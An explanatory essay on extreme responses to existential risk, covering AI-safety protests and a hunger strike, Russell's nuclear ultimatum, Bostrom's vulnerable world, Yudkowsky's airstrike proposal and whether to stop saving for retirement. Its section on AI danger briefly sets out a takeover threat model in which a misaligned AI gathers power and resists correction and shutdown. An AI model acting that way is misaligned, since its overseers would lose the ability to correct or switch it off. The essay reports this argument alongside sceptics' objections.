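# Extreme and unconventional responses to existential risk

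## What counts as an extreme response to an existential risk?

In November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Callender called on the company to "stop doing RSI" (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described the strike on 2 December, its tenth day.

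People who believe that humanity's survival is in danger respond in very different ways. Some vote or write to a politician. Others quit their jobs, stop saving for old age, block the doors of a company, ask governments to close down a whole industry or, in rare cases, turn to violence. People have long disagreed about whether the size of a danger can justify the more extreme responses. The disagreement is easier to follow once it is clear what the danger is, who is responding to it and what "extreme" means.

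### The danger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) reached this idea by classifying risks according to scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Moderate global warming and a nuclear war confined to India and Pakistan therefore fall outside the category, because humanity could recover from them. Bostrom does include an all-out war between the nuclear superpowers, because nobody could be sure that humanity would recover.

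Bostrom also ties risk to what people have reason to believe at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because the chance was above zero given what was known then. A response to a danger can therefore be reasonable even if the danger later turns out not to have been real.

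Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The argument that it could cause extinction starts from recursive self-improvement. If AI becomes better than people at AI research, each system can help to build a stronger successor, and AI may far surpass human ability. (According to Davis, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its technology had passed a threshold that calls for precautions against this.) The argument also holds that developers do not know how to give such a system exactly the goals they intend, and that a small mistake could be enough to cause extinction. Bostrom imagines a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. Even without malice, a system with the wrong goal would tend to gather power and resist correction,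 because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. A system much cleverer than its makers would probably succeed. Sceptics reject one or more of these steps. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself, and others doubt that self-improvement would be fast or that AI could acquire the means to kill everyone.

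A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. LeCun has put his below 0.01 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now focuses on the dangers of superintelligence, puts his above 95 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given figures between 10 and 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 14.4, which implies that a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. These numbers are hard to compare because people differ on whether they mean extinction or any irreversible loss of control, whether they are considering the next decade or a century, and whether they assume that somebody builds superintelligence or allow for the chance that nobody does. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural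 networks, has given two figures: more than 50 per cent as his own impression, and 10 to 20 per cent all things considered.

### The people

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, campaigners and supporters who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Historically, most have worked inside institutions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" by advocates working in AI companies, governments and think tanks, whose results include the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Some of the gains were later reversed, including the 2023 US executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded. Public protest came later and on a small scale.

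Two groups with similar names are prominent in the protests. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk. The group began with a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and, according to its *About Us*, had organised protests in thirteen countries a year later. It wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. PauseAI asks its protesters to pledge nonviolence, compliance with the law and "action over doom", partly to protect its reputation. It tells its volunteers that outsiders often dismiss the group's concerns as crazy, so "we need to be extra careful to not look crazy".

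Stop AI grew out of a disagreement over civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and without violence. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use this tactic. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, as saying, "I kicked them out." The two men launched Stop AI in 2024, and neither has belonged to it since 2025. Morgan (2026) reports that its members have blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut.

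The groups also want different things. PauseAI would let development resume once it was safe. Stop AI wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently and to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It argues that no experiment could show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever, so there would never be a safe time to resume. Few technologies would meet that standard, but Stop AI thinks it is appropriate when a single failure would be irreversible.

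### Three measures of a drastic response

A response is extreme if it involves great personal sacrifice, breaks strong social norms, or coerces or harms others. The table grades six acts separately on each of these three measures. The grades are rough and describe a typical case of each act.

| Act | Cost to the person | Departure from social norms | Coercion of or harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
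| Voting | Almost none | None | None directly |
| Leaving a career | Moderate to high | Low | None |
| Giving up a pension | None now, perhaps severe in old age | Moderate, though few people see it | None directly; relatives or the state may pay later |
| Hunger strike | Very high | High | No harm; pressure through publicity and conscience |
| Blockade | Moderate: arrest, perhaps a criminal record | High | Some: people cannot come and go freely |
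| Attack | Very high: prison | Extreme | Extreme |

The measures give the most clearly different results for a hunger strike, because the striker risks serious illness or death but takes nothing from anyone else. Anthropic's staff can walk past, and the company keeps every option it had before. The strike is arguably coercive in a weaker sense, because a person who makes a demand and accepts harm until somebody meets it is deliberately applying pressure. Callender has said as much, remarking that a long strike would be bad press for Anthropic, as Ferreira reported in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (2026). But this pressure only works if the public or the company's managers care what happens to the striker.

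A blockade can work whether or not its targets care about the protesters. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demonstrated outside the company's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading, and that at least four were in handcuffs by mid-afternoon for blocking the front doors. Those four gave up far less than a hunger striker does, but unlike the rest of the crowd, they tried to take away other people's choice about whether to go in. An attack goes much further than a blockade. After the alleged attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and told Goldman that the suspect had never been a member.

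How much a person sacrifices depends on what they had to lose and on whether the feared event happens. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) names Joe Benton and Josh Engels, who were moving into independent AI safety research. Such a move keeps a person in the same line of work, but it may still be expensive, since Anthropic's flotation two months later made many people rich on paper. How much a leaver missed would depend on the shares they kept. Someone who gives up a pension loses out only if the catastrophe doesn't come before retirement, whereas a hunger striker suffers either way.

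People can agree on what someone did and still disagree about whether it was extreme, because they judge it by different norms. Stop AI's members accept arrest as part of the work, and Transformer notes that civil rights campaigners and suffragettes used arrest to gain attention. The same arrest would break PauseAI's code of conduct. For others in the movement, even a lawful demonstration is slightly out of character. Elmore has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

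The third measure, unlike the rest, concerns burdens placed on other people. People may accept great hardship, or a reputation for oddness, for reasons nobody else shares. But the targets of a blockade or an attack have not agreed to it, so the person who acts against them owes them a justification they could at least recognise as one.

### Personal acts and state policies

Private acts and government policies can both be drastic, but people can seek a drastic policy through ordinary acts. The campaign around Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* promotes a march in Washington for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Joining the march takes about a day and breaks no norm. The campaign's *March to Stop Superintelligence* justifies the ban with the strongest form of the extinction claim, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds such a system with anything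 like present techniques. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, set out a possible treaty of this kind, based on work with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Voting can serve a similar aim. Humans in Control, an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, hopes to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election, and its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

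Callender's strike has the opposite shape. It is an extreme act, and any one of eight conditions would end it, of which one is fairly small: a warning notice on Anthropic's products, as TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) explains. (Another is a treaty that halts AI development altogether.)

Some proposed policies would have much wider effects than any protester could. Stop AI suggests a legal limit on the number of calculations that developers may use to train a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI. The limit would eventually fall to a trillion, which a recent phone can perform in roughly a second, so nearly every neural network in use would exceed it. The group accepts that this might damage essential infrastructure and prefers that to extinction.

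Coercion by a state also differs from coercion by an individual. Governments already compel people through laws, and voters and courts can check them. A private person who blocks a door has no such authority, however good the cause. Someone can therefore consistently support a worldwide ban backed by force and oppose every attempt by individuals to impose one.

### A conclusion or a symptom?

Stop AI bases the case for its methods on the fact that nobody knows when AI will surpass humans. If campaigners wrongly assume that this is a year or two away, they will have wasted effort and acquired criminal records, but if they wrongly assume that it is decades away, everybody may die, because no one can turn off a superintelligence. Stop AI considers the second mistake so much worse that people should do "everything possible, short of violence", and says that criminal records do not matter "if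 we're all dead". The argument also depends on whether blockades would help. Stop AI cites research on how often peaceful mass movements overthrow governments, which is a different goal from stopping a technology, and it concedes that civil disobedience may not work.

Others point to fear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. Inside the movement, Stop AI organiser Wynd Kaufmyn told Morgan she feared that anxiety about a coming catastrophe had caused one of the group's founders to disappear in November 2025.

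Stated beliefs do little to distinguish the two accounts. Amodei's p(doom) overlaps with Hinton's lower figure, yet Amodei runs a company that builds advanced AI, while Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public about it. Both accounts can also be true of the same person, since being frightened or calm doesn't determine whether someone's argument is sound. A conclusion should change when the reasons for it change, but worry may persist. Callender has promised to stop if some other use of the time would do more good, or if the strike damages Callender's health beyond limits set in advance. These conditions suggest someone weighing benefits against harms, though a very worried person could write the same ones.

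## What extreme or unusual remedies have been proposed, from nuclear war to AI?

### An ultimatum to the Soviet Union

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote *The Bomb and Civilization* (Russell, 1945) within days of the attack on Hiroshima. He predicted that if both sides in the next war had atomic bombs, they would destroy every large city and leave the survivors in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages. He wanted an international authority to control all the world's uranium, have the sole power to make atomic bombs and command enough troops to guard them. But he doubted that the United States or the Soviet Union would agree to this, so he described another policy that he thought less desirable but still better than the end of civilised life. He expected only the United States to have the bomb for the next few years, during which it could force every country outside an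 American alliance to disarm. If that took "one or two wars", he expected them to be short.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Bertrand Russell was by then arguing for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, found more than a dozen public statements from 1945 to 1948 in which Russell discussed Russia and war. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that he wanted an alliance powerful enough to tell the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms or face war. He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government, provided the war came soon.

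Scholars disagree about whether Russell was advocating war. Perkins thinks it depends on what Russell expected. Someone who makes a threat believing that the other side will give in isn't recommending anything he thinks will cause a war, and most of Russell's public statements up to 1947 fit that description. But in a private letter of May 1948 to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, Russell backed the threat while admitting that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war". *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (Blitz, 2002) focuses instead on whether the Soviet Union had a choice. It could have avoided Russell's war by accepting international control, whereas the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly asked why America should wait until tomorrow to bomb Russia, offered it no such option. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thinks that this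 difference almost disappears when an ultimatum demands that a country give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that the Soviet Union would have lost only its freedom to arm and make war, and could have stayed socialist.

The label matters less than it may seem, because a threat is only useful if the person making it is ready to carry it out. Russell accepted this in a 1959 interview, saying "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." The threat might also have made agreement harder. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the policy of containing Soviet expansion, warned in 1947 that threats could make it too damaging for Moscow to yield. Russell does not seem to have known Kennan's argument, and Blitz counts this as a weakness in Russell's plan. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, would have started one without the Russians if necessary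 and tried to bring them in later.

No Western government issued the ultimatum, although Perkins notes that Pentagon planners were secretly planning surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union in the same years. The ultimatum depended on only one side being able to fight an atomic war, so it no longer made sense after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Russell's reputation on the left continued to suffer. According to Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 that his remarks on preventive war were incompatible with being its president.

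### From ultimatum to civil disobedience

Ten years later Russell was trying to get rid of the weapons he had once wanted the West to use as a threat. Both superpowers now had hydrogen bombs, and he wanted Britain to give up its own weapons whatever other countries did. He became president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) when it began in 1958. McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* recounts that he resigned in October 1960 to lead the Committee of 100, which was prepared to use civil disobedience. On 18 February 1961, aged 88, he sat in the street outside the Ministry of Defence with thousands of others for nearly three hours.

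Russell (1961) gave two reasons for the change of tactics in *Civil disobedience*. Newspapers had grown used to CND's activities but were sure to report people breaking the law. If everybody who disapproved of the government's policy joined in, the government could not carry it out. The *New Statesman*, which printed the article, told its readers that it agreed with neither his assumptions nor his tactics.

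That September a London magistrate sentenced Russell to two months in prison, later reduced to a week because of his health, after he refused to promise to keep the peace. The charge came under a 1361 law that Parliament had meant for armed men wandering about England after a war with France, according to Time's *Philosopher in Jail*. Russell told the court that a conviction would help his cause, and it did bring publicity. Well-known actors and playwrights joined the next sit-down, in Trafalgar Square, where police made 1,314 arrests, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive. But Britain kept its nuclear weapons, and by early 1962 the Committee's main organisers were in prison. Russell had to cancel a sit-down of 7,000 people planned for that September because he could not find enough support.

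Time headed its story of the trial with a remark that reporters had attributed to Russell in 1948, to the effect that the West must either fight Russia before it got the bomb or "lie down". Russell had disputed press reports of that talk, but his two remedies did point in opposite directions. Blitz's explanation is that Russell wanted a world government throughout, but saw Soviet refusal as the main obstacle to peace in the 1940s and the arms race itself as the main obstacle in the 1950s. Threatening the Soviet Union might have worked before it had the bomb but would have been suicidal afterward. Russell was about as frightened in 1961 as he had been in 1945, so fear alone can't explain either remedy, but his view of which actions would work had changed.

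### Psychedelic diplomacy

Other people in the early 1960s thought the trouble lay in leaders' minds. Timothy Leary, a psychologist at Harvard, was running experiments with psilocybin, a hallucinogen found in certain mushrooms, and later with LSD. He believed that social conflict usually had a neurological cause, and said that "the cure is biochemical". *Acid Dreams* (Lee and Shlain, 1985) describes the evening in December 1960 when the poet Allen Ginsberg took psilocybin at Leary's house. Ginsberg wanted to telephone John F. Kennedy, Nikita Khrushchev and Mao Zedong to talk them out of war, but this was impractical, so he called the novelist Jack Kerouac instead.

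The writer Aldous Huxley had advised Leary to give the drugs to people in positions of influence, whereas Ginsberg wanted everyone to have them. Either way, the hope was that people who had seen past their usual habits of thought would lose interest in fighting each other. Wilson (1964), in *Timothy Leary and his Psychological H-Bomb*, connected this hope with Einstein's saying that atomic energy had changed everything except the way people think. Charles Olson, another poet who took psilocybin with Leary, recalled him arguing that humanity would destroy itself unless everybody tried the drug, which Olson thought was "rather thin politics".

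There is little evidence that anyone in Leary's circle reached a head of government. In a 1983 memoir, Leary recalled that Mary Pinchot, a Washington painter who was having an affair with Kennedy, had asked him how to guide LSD sessions for powerful men. But Ecstatic Integration, a publication on psychedelics, notes that nobody knows whether she and Kennedy ever had such a session. Pinchot died in 1964, long before the memoir appeared.

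A later attempt involved MDMA, or Ecstasy. Carol Rosin, a consultant on space and missile defence and a friend of Leary's, says she took a suitcase of it to Moscow in 1985, shortly before Soviet officials were due to negotiate with Ronald Reagan. Rick Doblin, who later founded a leading organisation for psychedelic research, says he supplied the thousand doses. Elder (2021), in *Psychedelics*, interviewed both, along with two sceptics. Michael Pollan, who has written a history of psychedelics, thought it highly unlikely that the drug reached its intended recipients, and the physicist and historian David Kaiser doubted that it reached the centres of power in the Kremlin. Rosin insists that she personally gave it to friends who included scientists and defence figures. Doblin still thinks psychedelics could help negotiators listen, perhaps during a week-long meeting between two nations, but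 he would have them treat any decision as tentative until they were sober. Pollan thinks the idea is worth studying. Nobody has tested it on arms negotiators, and even if they felt warmer towards each other, their governments' instructions might not change.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industry, which is why only a few states have them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people. Deterrence would fail against those who did not mind dying, and governments could not keep such a simple method secret for long.

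Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but it keeps drawing and can't put a ball back.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups or individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve serious coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom sets the bar for devastation lower than for an existential risk, at anything at least as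 bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

Bostrom considers several solutions. Governments could hold back the most dangerous technologies or try to change people's motives, but neither would work reliably enough against easy nukes. That leaves very effective policing within countries and global governance that could make every country take part. As an extreme example of such policing, he imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI scans the recordings and passes suspicious ones to officials, who can send the police.

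Bostrom does not recommend building this system now, and its sarcastic name suggests that he expects readers to dislike it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that a tyrant could use the system, and that a worldwide tyranny nobody could overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe. If the hypothesis is true, it is a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but people would still have to weigh it against the reasons not to have them. A government may have no time to set up the system if it waits for proof of a black ball, but acting early may create a tyranny to prevent a danger that never existed.

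### Airstrikes on rogue data centres

Unlike making easy nukes, training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive chips in buildings that are hard to hide. In principle, a government could control it by watching the chips and leaving ordinary people alone. Yudkowsky proposed a ban along these lines in *TIME* on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Others worried about AI had just called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, which he thought was far too little.

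In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira read out the passage that drew the most controversy. In it, Yudkowsky asks governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to limit the computing power anyone may use for training. The limit would fall as training became more efficient, and it would apply to governments and armies too. States would immediately make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad, and would track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he writes, the others should fear war with it less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike."

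Some opponents reported this as a call to bomb data centres, and others as a call to attack them with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky rejects both versions in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He says he was describing how states might protect a ban already in force, and that a conventional missile would be enough. He also argues that unlawful attacks by individuals could not stop AI. The nuclear version is wrong but has some basis, because he had also written in *TIME* that countries should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Accepting the risk that an enemy might retaliate is different from using nuclear weapons oneself, but it is still a great deal to accept, and critics can object to it without misstating his position.

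Yudkowsky mentions airstrikes because he thinks people are safer when they know in advance exactly what will provoke the use of force against them. He thinks that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness, and that a similar misunderstanding led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait. For AI, he gives the example of an unmonitored data center in North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. He would have the United States and China tell North Korea plainly that they were terrified and would destroy the data center with conventional weapons if it was not shut down. He doubts that North Korea would then start a nuclear war. Like Russell's ultimatum, the plan depends on a threat that the people making it hope never to carry out, and Kennan's warning about prestige also applies.

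A few days after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, the AI engineer John Alioto argued against the article in a conversation with Shapira, who hosts the programme *Doom Debates* and shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction. Alioto argued that nobody can justify a figure like Shapira's p(doom) of about 50 per cent, so nobody can justify a policy that rests on it. He also called the policy reckless whatever the probability, because it makes no exception for allies or for countries that never signed, people work in data centres, and a cluster under the Kremlin would presumably be a target. He thought violent language discredits a cause, and told Shapira to be like Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned peacefully against nuclear war, rather than the Weather Underground, an American group that planted bombs. Alioto did not hold Shapira responsible for anybody else's crimes.

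Shapira replied that every law leads to force if people break it and keep resisting, so a treaty with an enforcement clause is no more a call for violence than any other law. That is a good answer to the charge that Yudkowsky was inciting people, though it works less well for a country that never joined the treaty. Shapira spoke of enforcing it against a "violator", but under international law a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and Yudkowsky's passage is explicitly about a country outside the agreement. Yudkowsky has to argue that consent isn't the right test, because superintelligence would kill people elsewhere who had never agreed to the risk either. Anyone who accepts his view of the danger will find this persuasive, but someone who thinks the danger remote will see an unprovoked attack on a sovereign state.

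A reporter asked about the article at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky's institute later drafted a treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, but no government has adopted it.

### Making people cleverer

Some supporters of a treaty would like to use the time it would provide to produce people who are much better at solving AI alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. They think the problem may be too hard for humans as they are now.

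The most developed method is embryo selection. A couple having fertility treatment may produce several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each. Thousands of genetic variants have a small statistical link with intelligence. The laboratory adds up their effects to score each embryo, and the parents choose the one that scores highest. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gain, assuming that the selectable part of intelligence varies among embryos of the same parents with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, a gain of 11.5 points. The best of a hundred would gain only about 19, because each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

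Those figures assume a nearly perfect test. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the tests available in 2019 would realistically yield an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, too small to matter for AI safety. Enthusiasts therefore hope for more powerful techniques. If scientists could grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells, they could breed several generations in the laboratory and select from each one. Gene editing might change many variants in a single embryo, but researchers would first have to find out which variants cause higher intelligence and which are only correlated with it.

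Another route is brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. An emulation could think faster than a living person, and its owners could copy it. In 2024 scientists published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map of the connections does not show everything a simulation would need.

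The main practical problem is time. A child conceived in 2026, however gifted, would not be doing original research until about 2050, and the better techniques do not exist yet. Human enhancement is therefore no use to anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, unless someone stops AI first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present it as one of the more promising things to do during a long halt. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on AI safety for years before co-founding the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes the use of genetics in reproduction. In 2025 he was presenting smarter people as one of humanity's best hopes.

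One ethical objection is that the children's genes would be chosen to serve someone else's plan, and the children might want nothing to do with AI. Editing errors could pass to their descendants. A variant that raises intelligence may also raise the risk of an illness, and the scores work less well for people without European ancestry because most of the data come from Europeans. Rich families would probably benefit first. The idea also reminds many people of the eugenics movement, which led governments to sterilise people they considered unfit. Supporters answer that they want parents to choose freely, whereas eugenicists used compulsion. A separate worry about emulations is that a copied mind might be able to suffer and would have no way to leave.

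A further, strategic objection is that a cleverer generation might build the next AI systems sooner, since clever people built the ones that the AI safety movement fears. Supporters expect that such people would also see the danger more clearly. They might, but many of today's most gifted AI researchers know the arguments about this danger and continue their work.

### The evidence that ordinary means would fail

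These proposals all depend on the claim that ordinary means are too slow or too weak. In the 1940s Russell supported this claim by pointing out that Britain and France's appeasement of Hitler had failed to prevent war and that the Soviet Union had just rejected the Baruch Plan. But these examples showed only that diplomacy had failed twice. Perkins thinks Russell underestimated the possibility of peaceful coexistence, which Russell came to support after Stalin's death. Treaties came later and took decades to have much effect. As Alioto reminded Shapira, the world had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has perhaps 12,000 now.

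In 1961 Russell had evidence that the danger of nuclear war was real. Warning systems had mistaken the moon and flights of geese for Russian missiles. The defence expert Oskar Morgenstern thought nuclear war more likely than not, and the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. No nuclear weapon went off in war or by accident in that time. Snow was wrong to call it certain, though the risk may not have been small, since the world may have been lucky. The false alarms were real, but they were not evidence that sitting in the road would succeed where marching had failed.

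Leary's best evidence came from a prison experiment in Massachusetts. Lee and Shlain report that he gave psilocybin to 32 inmates, and that only a quarter of those who took it ended up in jail again, compared with a normal rate of 80 per cent. But Wilson, who admired Leary, wrote that most of the men were back inside a year after other people took over the project. The experiment also did not test whether arms negotiations needed drugs.

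Bostrom uses a thought experiment to argue that ordinary policing would obviously fail if a technology like easily made nuclear weapons arrived, but no one can say how likely such a technology is. Supporters of human enhancement point out that people have worked on alignment for about two decades without solving it. But mathematicians have taken far longer to solve some problems, and very few people worked on alignment for most of those two decades.

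Yudkowsky's evidence is the most specific, and others can check it. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that nobody in the AI industry is irreplaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him, and if Google gave up AI, its researchers would go to other companies. If one country banned the work, the work would move to another. This is a strong argument that a ban would have to cover the whole world, but it is less helpful for judging whether a gradual approach could achieve one. Yudkowsky's precedent is the international effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union built together over many years. It has kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb anyway. The world has survived those failures, but Yudkowsky does not believe it would survive even one with superintelligence.

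## Should someone who fears catastrophe stop saving for old age?

A pension is only useful if the saver lives to draw it and money still buys things. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years therefore has a reason to spend the money now. Whether they should depends on how likely the catastrophe is to happen before they retire, and on how badly they would need the money if it never came.

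### What worried people say they do

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, still has a 401(k) (a tax-advantaged American workplace pension account) from his time as an engineer at Google, but he has not paid into it for about ten years. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, as Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026).

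In *What does it do to your daily life*, Soares and Yudkowsky confirm that neither of them pays into a 401(k), but they say the question isn't "very informative" in their case. Their investments have done so well that they could retire comfortably tomorrow, even if the world lasted into their old age, so their example is less useful to other savers than it seems. They think Soares's career better shows how the belief changed his life, since in 2014 he accepted a third of his former salary to work on the problem.

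Other accounts come from people with less money. One Londoner, writing about their growing fear of AI, recalls an alignment researcher saying at a party in 2022 that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension because they all doubted they would need it. This is a second-hand report about one unnamed employer, whose staff had reduced their pensions but not given them up. The same writer knew a PhD student in machine learning who believed AI would kill him and felt alone because his laboratory treated the idea as science fiction. A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him.

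Yanni started an online discussion to collect stories like these. One person, who had believed since 2015 that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, was living very cheaply to have time for research. They also did not want children until life-extending treatments reached the world's poor, which has little to do with fearing AI. Another had burned out, quit a job and stopped doing anything they didn't want to do. It is hard to know how much of this was because of AI. Yanni also asked mainly for replies from people who had made big changes, so the discussion can't show how common such changes are. Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The first two replies favoured saving.

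Nobody seems to have counted the people who have stopped saving because they expect extinction. Surveys have asked whether people fear that AI will hurt their savings or jobs. In one by the pension company TIAA, 51 per cent of Generation Z feared that AI would shrink their retirement savings (Fore, 2026, *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most*). *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds* (Cohen, 2026) describes similar worries about losing work to AI. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to save more. Salon interviewed people outside the AI debate who reason as Soares does. They expected the economy or society to collapse, so they were not saving. One of them, a political consultant, doubted that the world could sustain capitalism for another decade.

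### The break-even calculation

Suppose a 30-year-old has $1,000 to save or spend and plans to retire at 65. At a return of 4 per cent a year after inflation, the money grows to about $3,950 in 35 years. If a catastrophe comes first, the saver gets nothing. Assume for now that a dollar is worth as much to this person in old age as it is today. If p is the chance of catastrophe before retirement, saving wins when

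(1 − p) × 3.95 > 1

Spending is therefore better than saving only if p is above about 75 per cent, or roughly 3.8 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly over the 35 years. This annual risk is close to the 4 per cent rate of return because each year's growth in the money is offset by the lower chance of being there to spend it.

Most p(doom) estimates are well below 75 per cent. Saving would still be much better than spending at Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, or at the 5 per cent median among AI researchers, even if all the danger fell before retirement. At Yudkowsky's figure of more than 95 per cent, spending would be better, provided he expects the catastrophe soon enough.

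For Soares, the answer depends on how much risk he expects after the next ten years. A 50 per cent chance of catastrophe in a decade is equivalent to about 6.7 per cent a year. If the risk continued at that rate, the chance of catastrophe within 35 years would be about 91 per cent, and the person in the example should spend. If the danger ended after ten years, perhaps because governments had brought AI under control, the 35-year chance would stay at 50 per cent, and the same person should save.

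### Changing the assumptions

Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, gives the average American retiree's Social Security payment as $2,095 a month, or about $25,000 a year. Someone who now lives on $50,000 a year and saves nothing would have to halve their spending in retirement. A dollar usually matters more to people who have less to spend, and economists often assume it is worth twice as much to a person who has half as much. On that assumption, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 87 per cent for spending the money now to be better than saving it.

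The same principle can count against saving. Fortune (2021) reported research finding that many young workers who save little are doing what economic models recommend. People whose pay is likely to rise will find it easier to save later, so they may have reason to wait even if there is no risk of catastrophe. The principle also explains why Soares and Yudkowsky lose so little by not saving, since they already have enough that another dollar at 70 would hardly matter to them.

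Many American employers add money to a worker's 401(k) when the worker does, so a worker who contributes nothing also loses the employer's contribution. The table shows how much such changes shift the break-even point. The saver is 35 years from retirement in every row except the last.

| Assumption | Spending wins if the chance of catastrophe before retirement is above |
|---|---|
| A dollar is worth the same at both dates | 75 per cent |
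| The employer adds 50 cents for each dollar | 83 per cent |
| The employer adds a dollar for each dollar | 87 per cent |
| A dollar is worth twice as much in old age | 87 per cent |
| The employer doubles the money and a dollar is worth twice as much | 94 per cent |
| A dollar is worth half as much in old age | 49 per cent |
| Retirement is 15 years away | 44 per cent |

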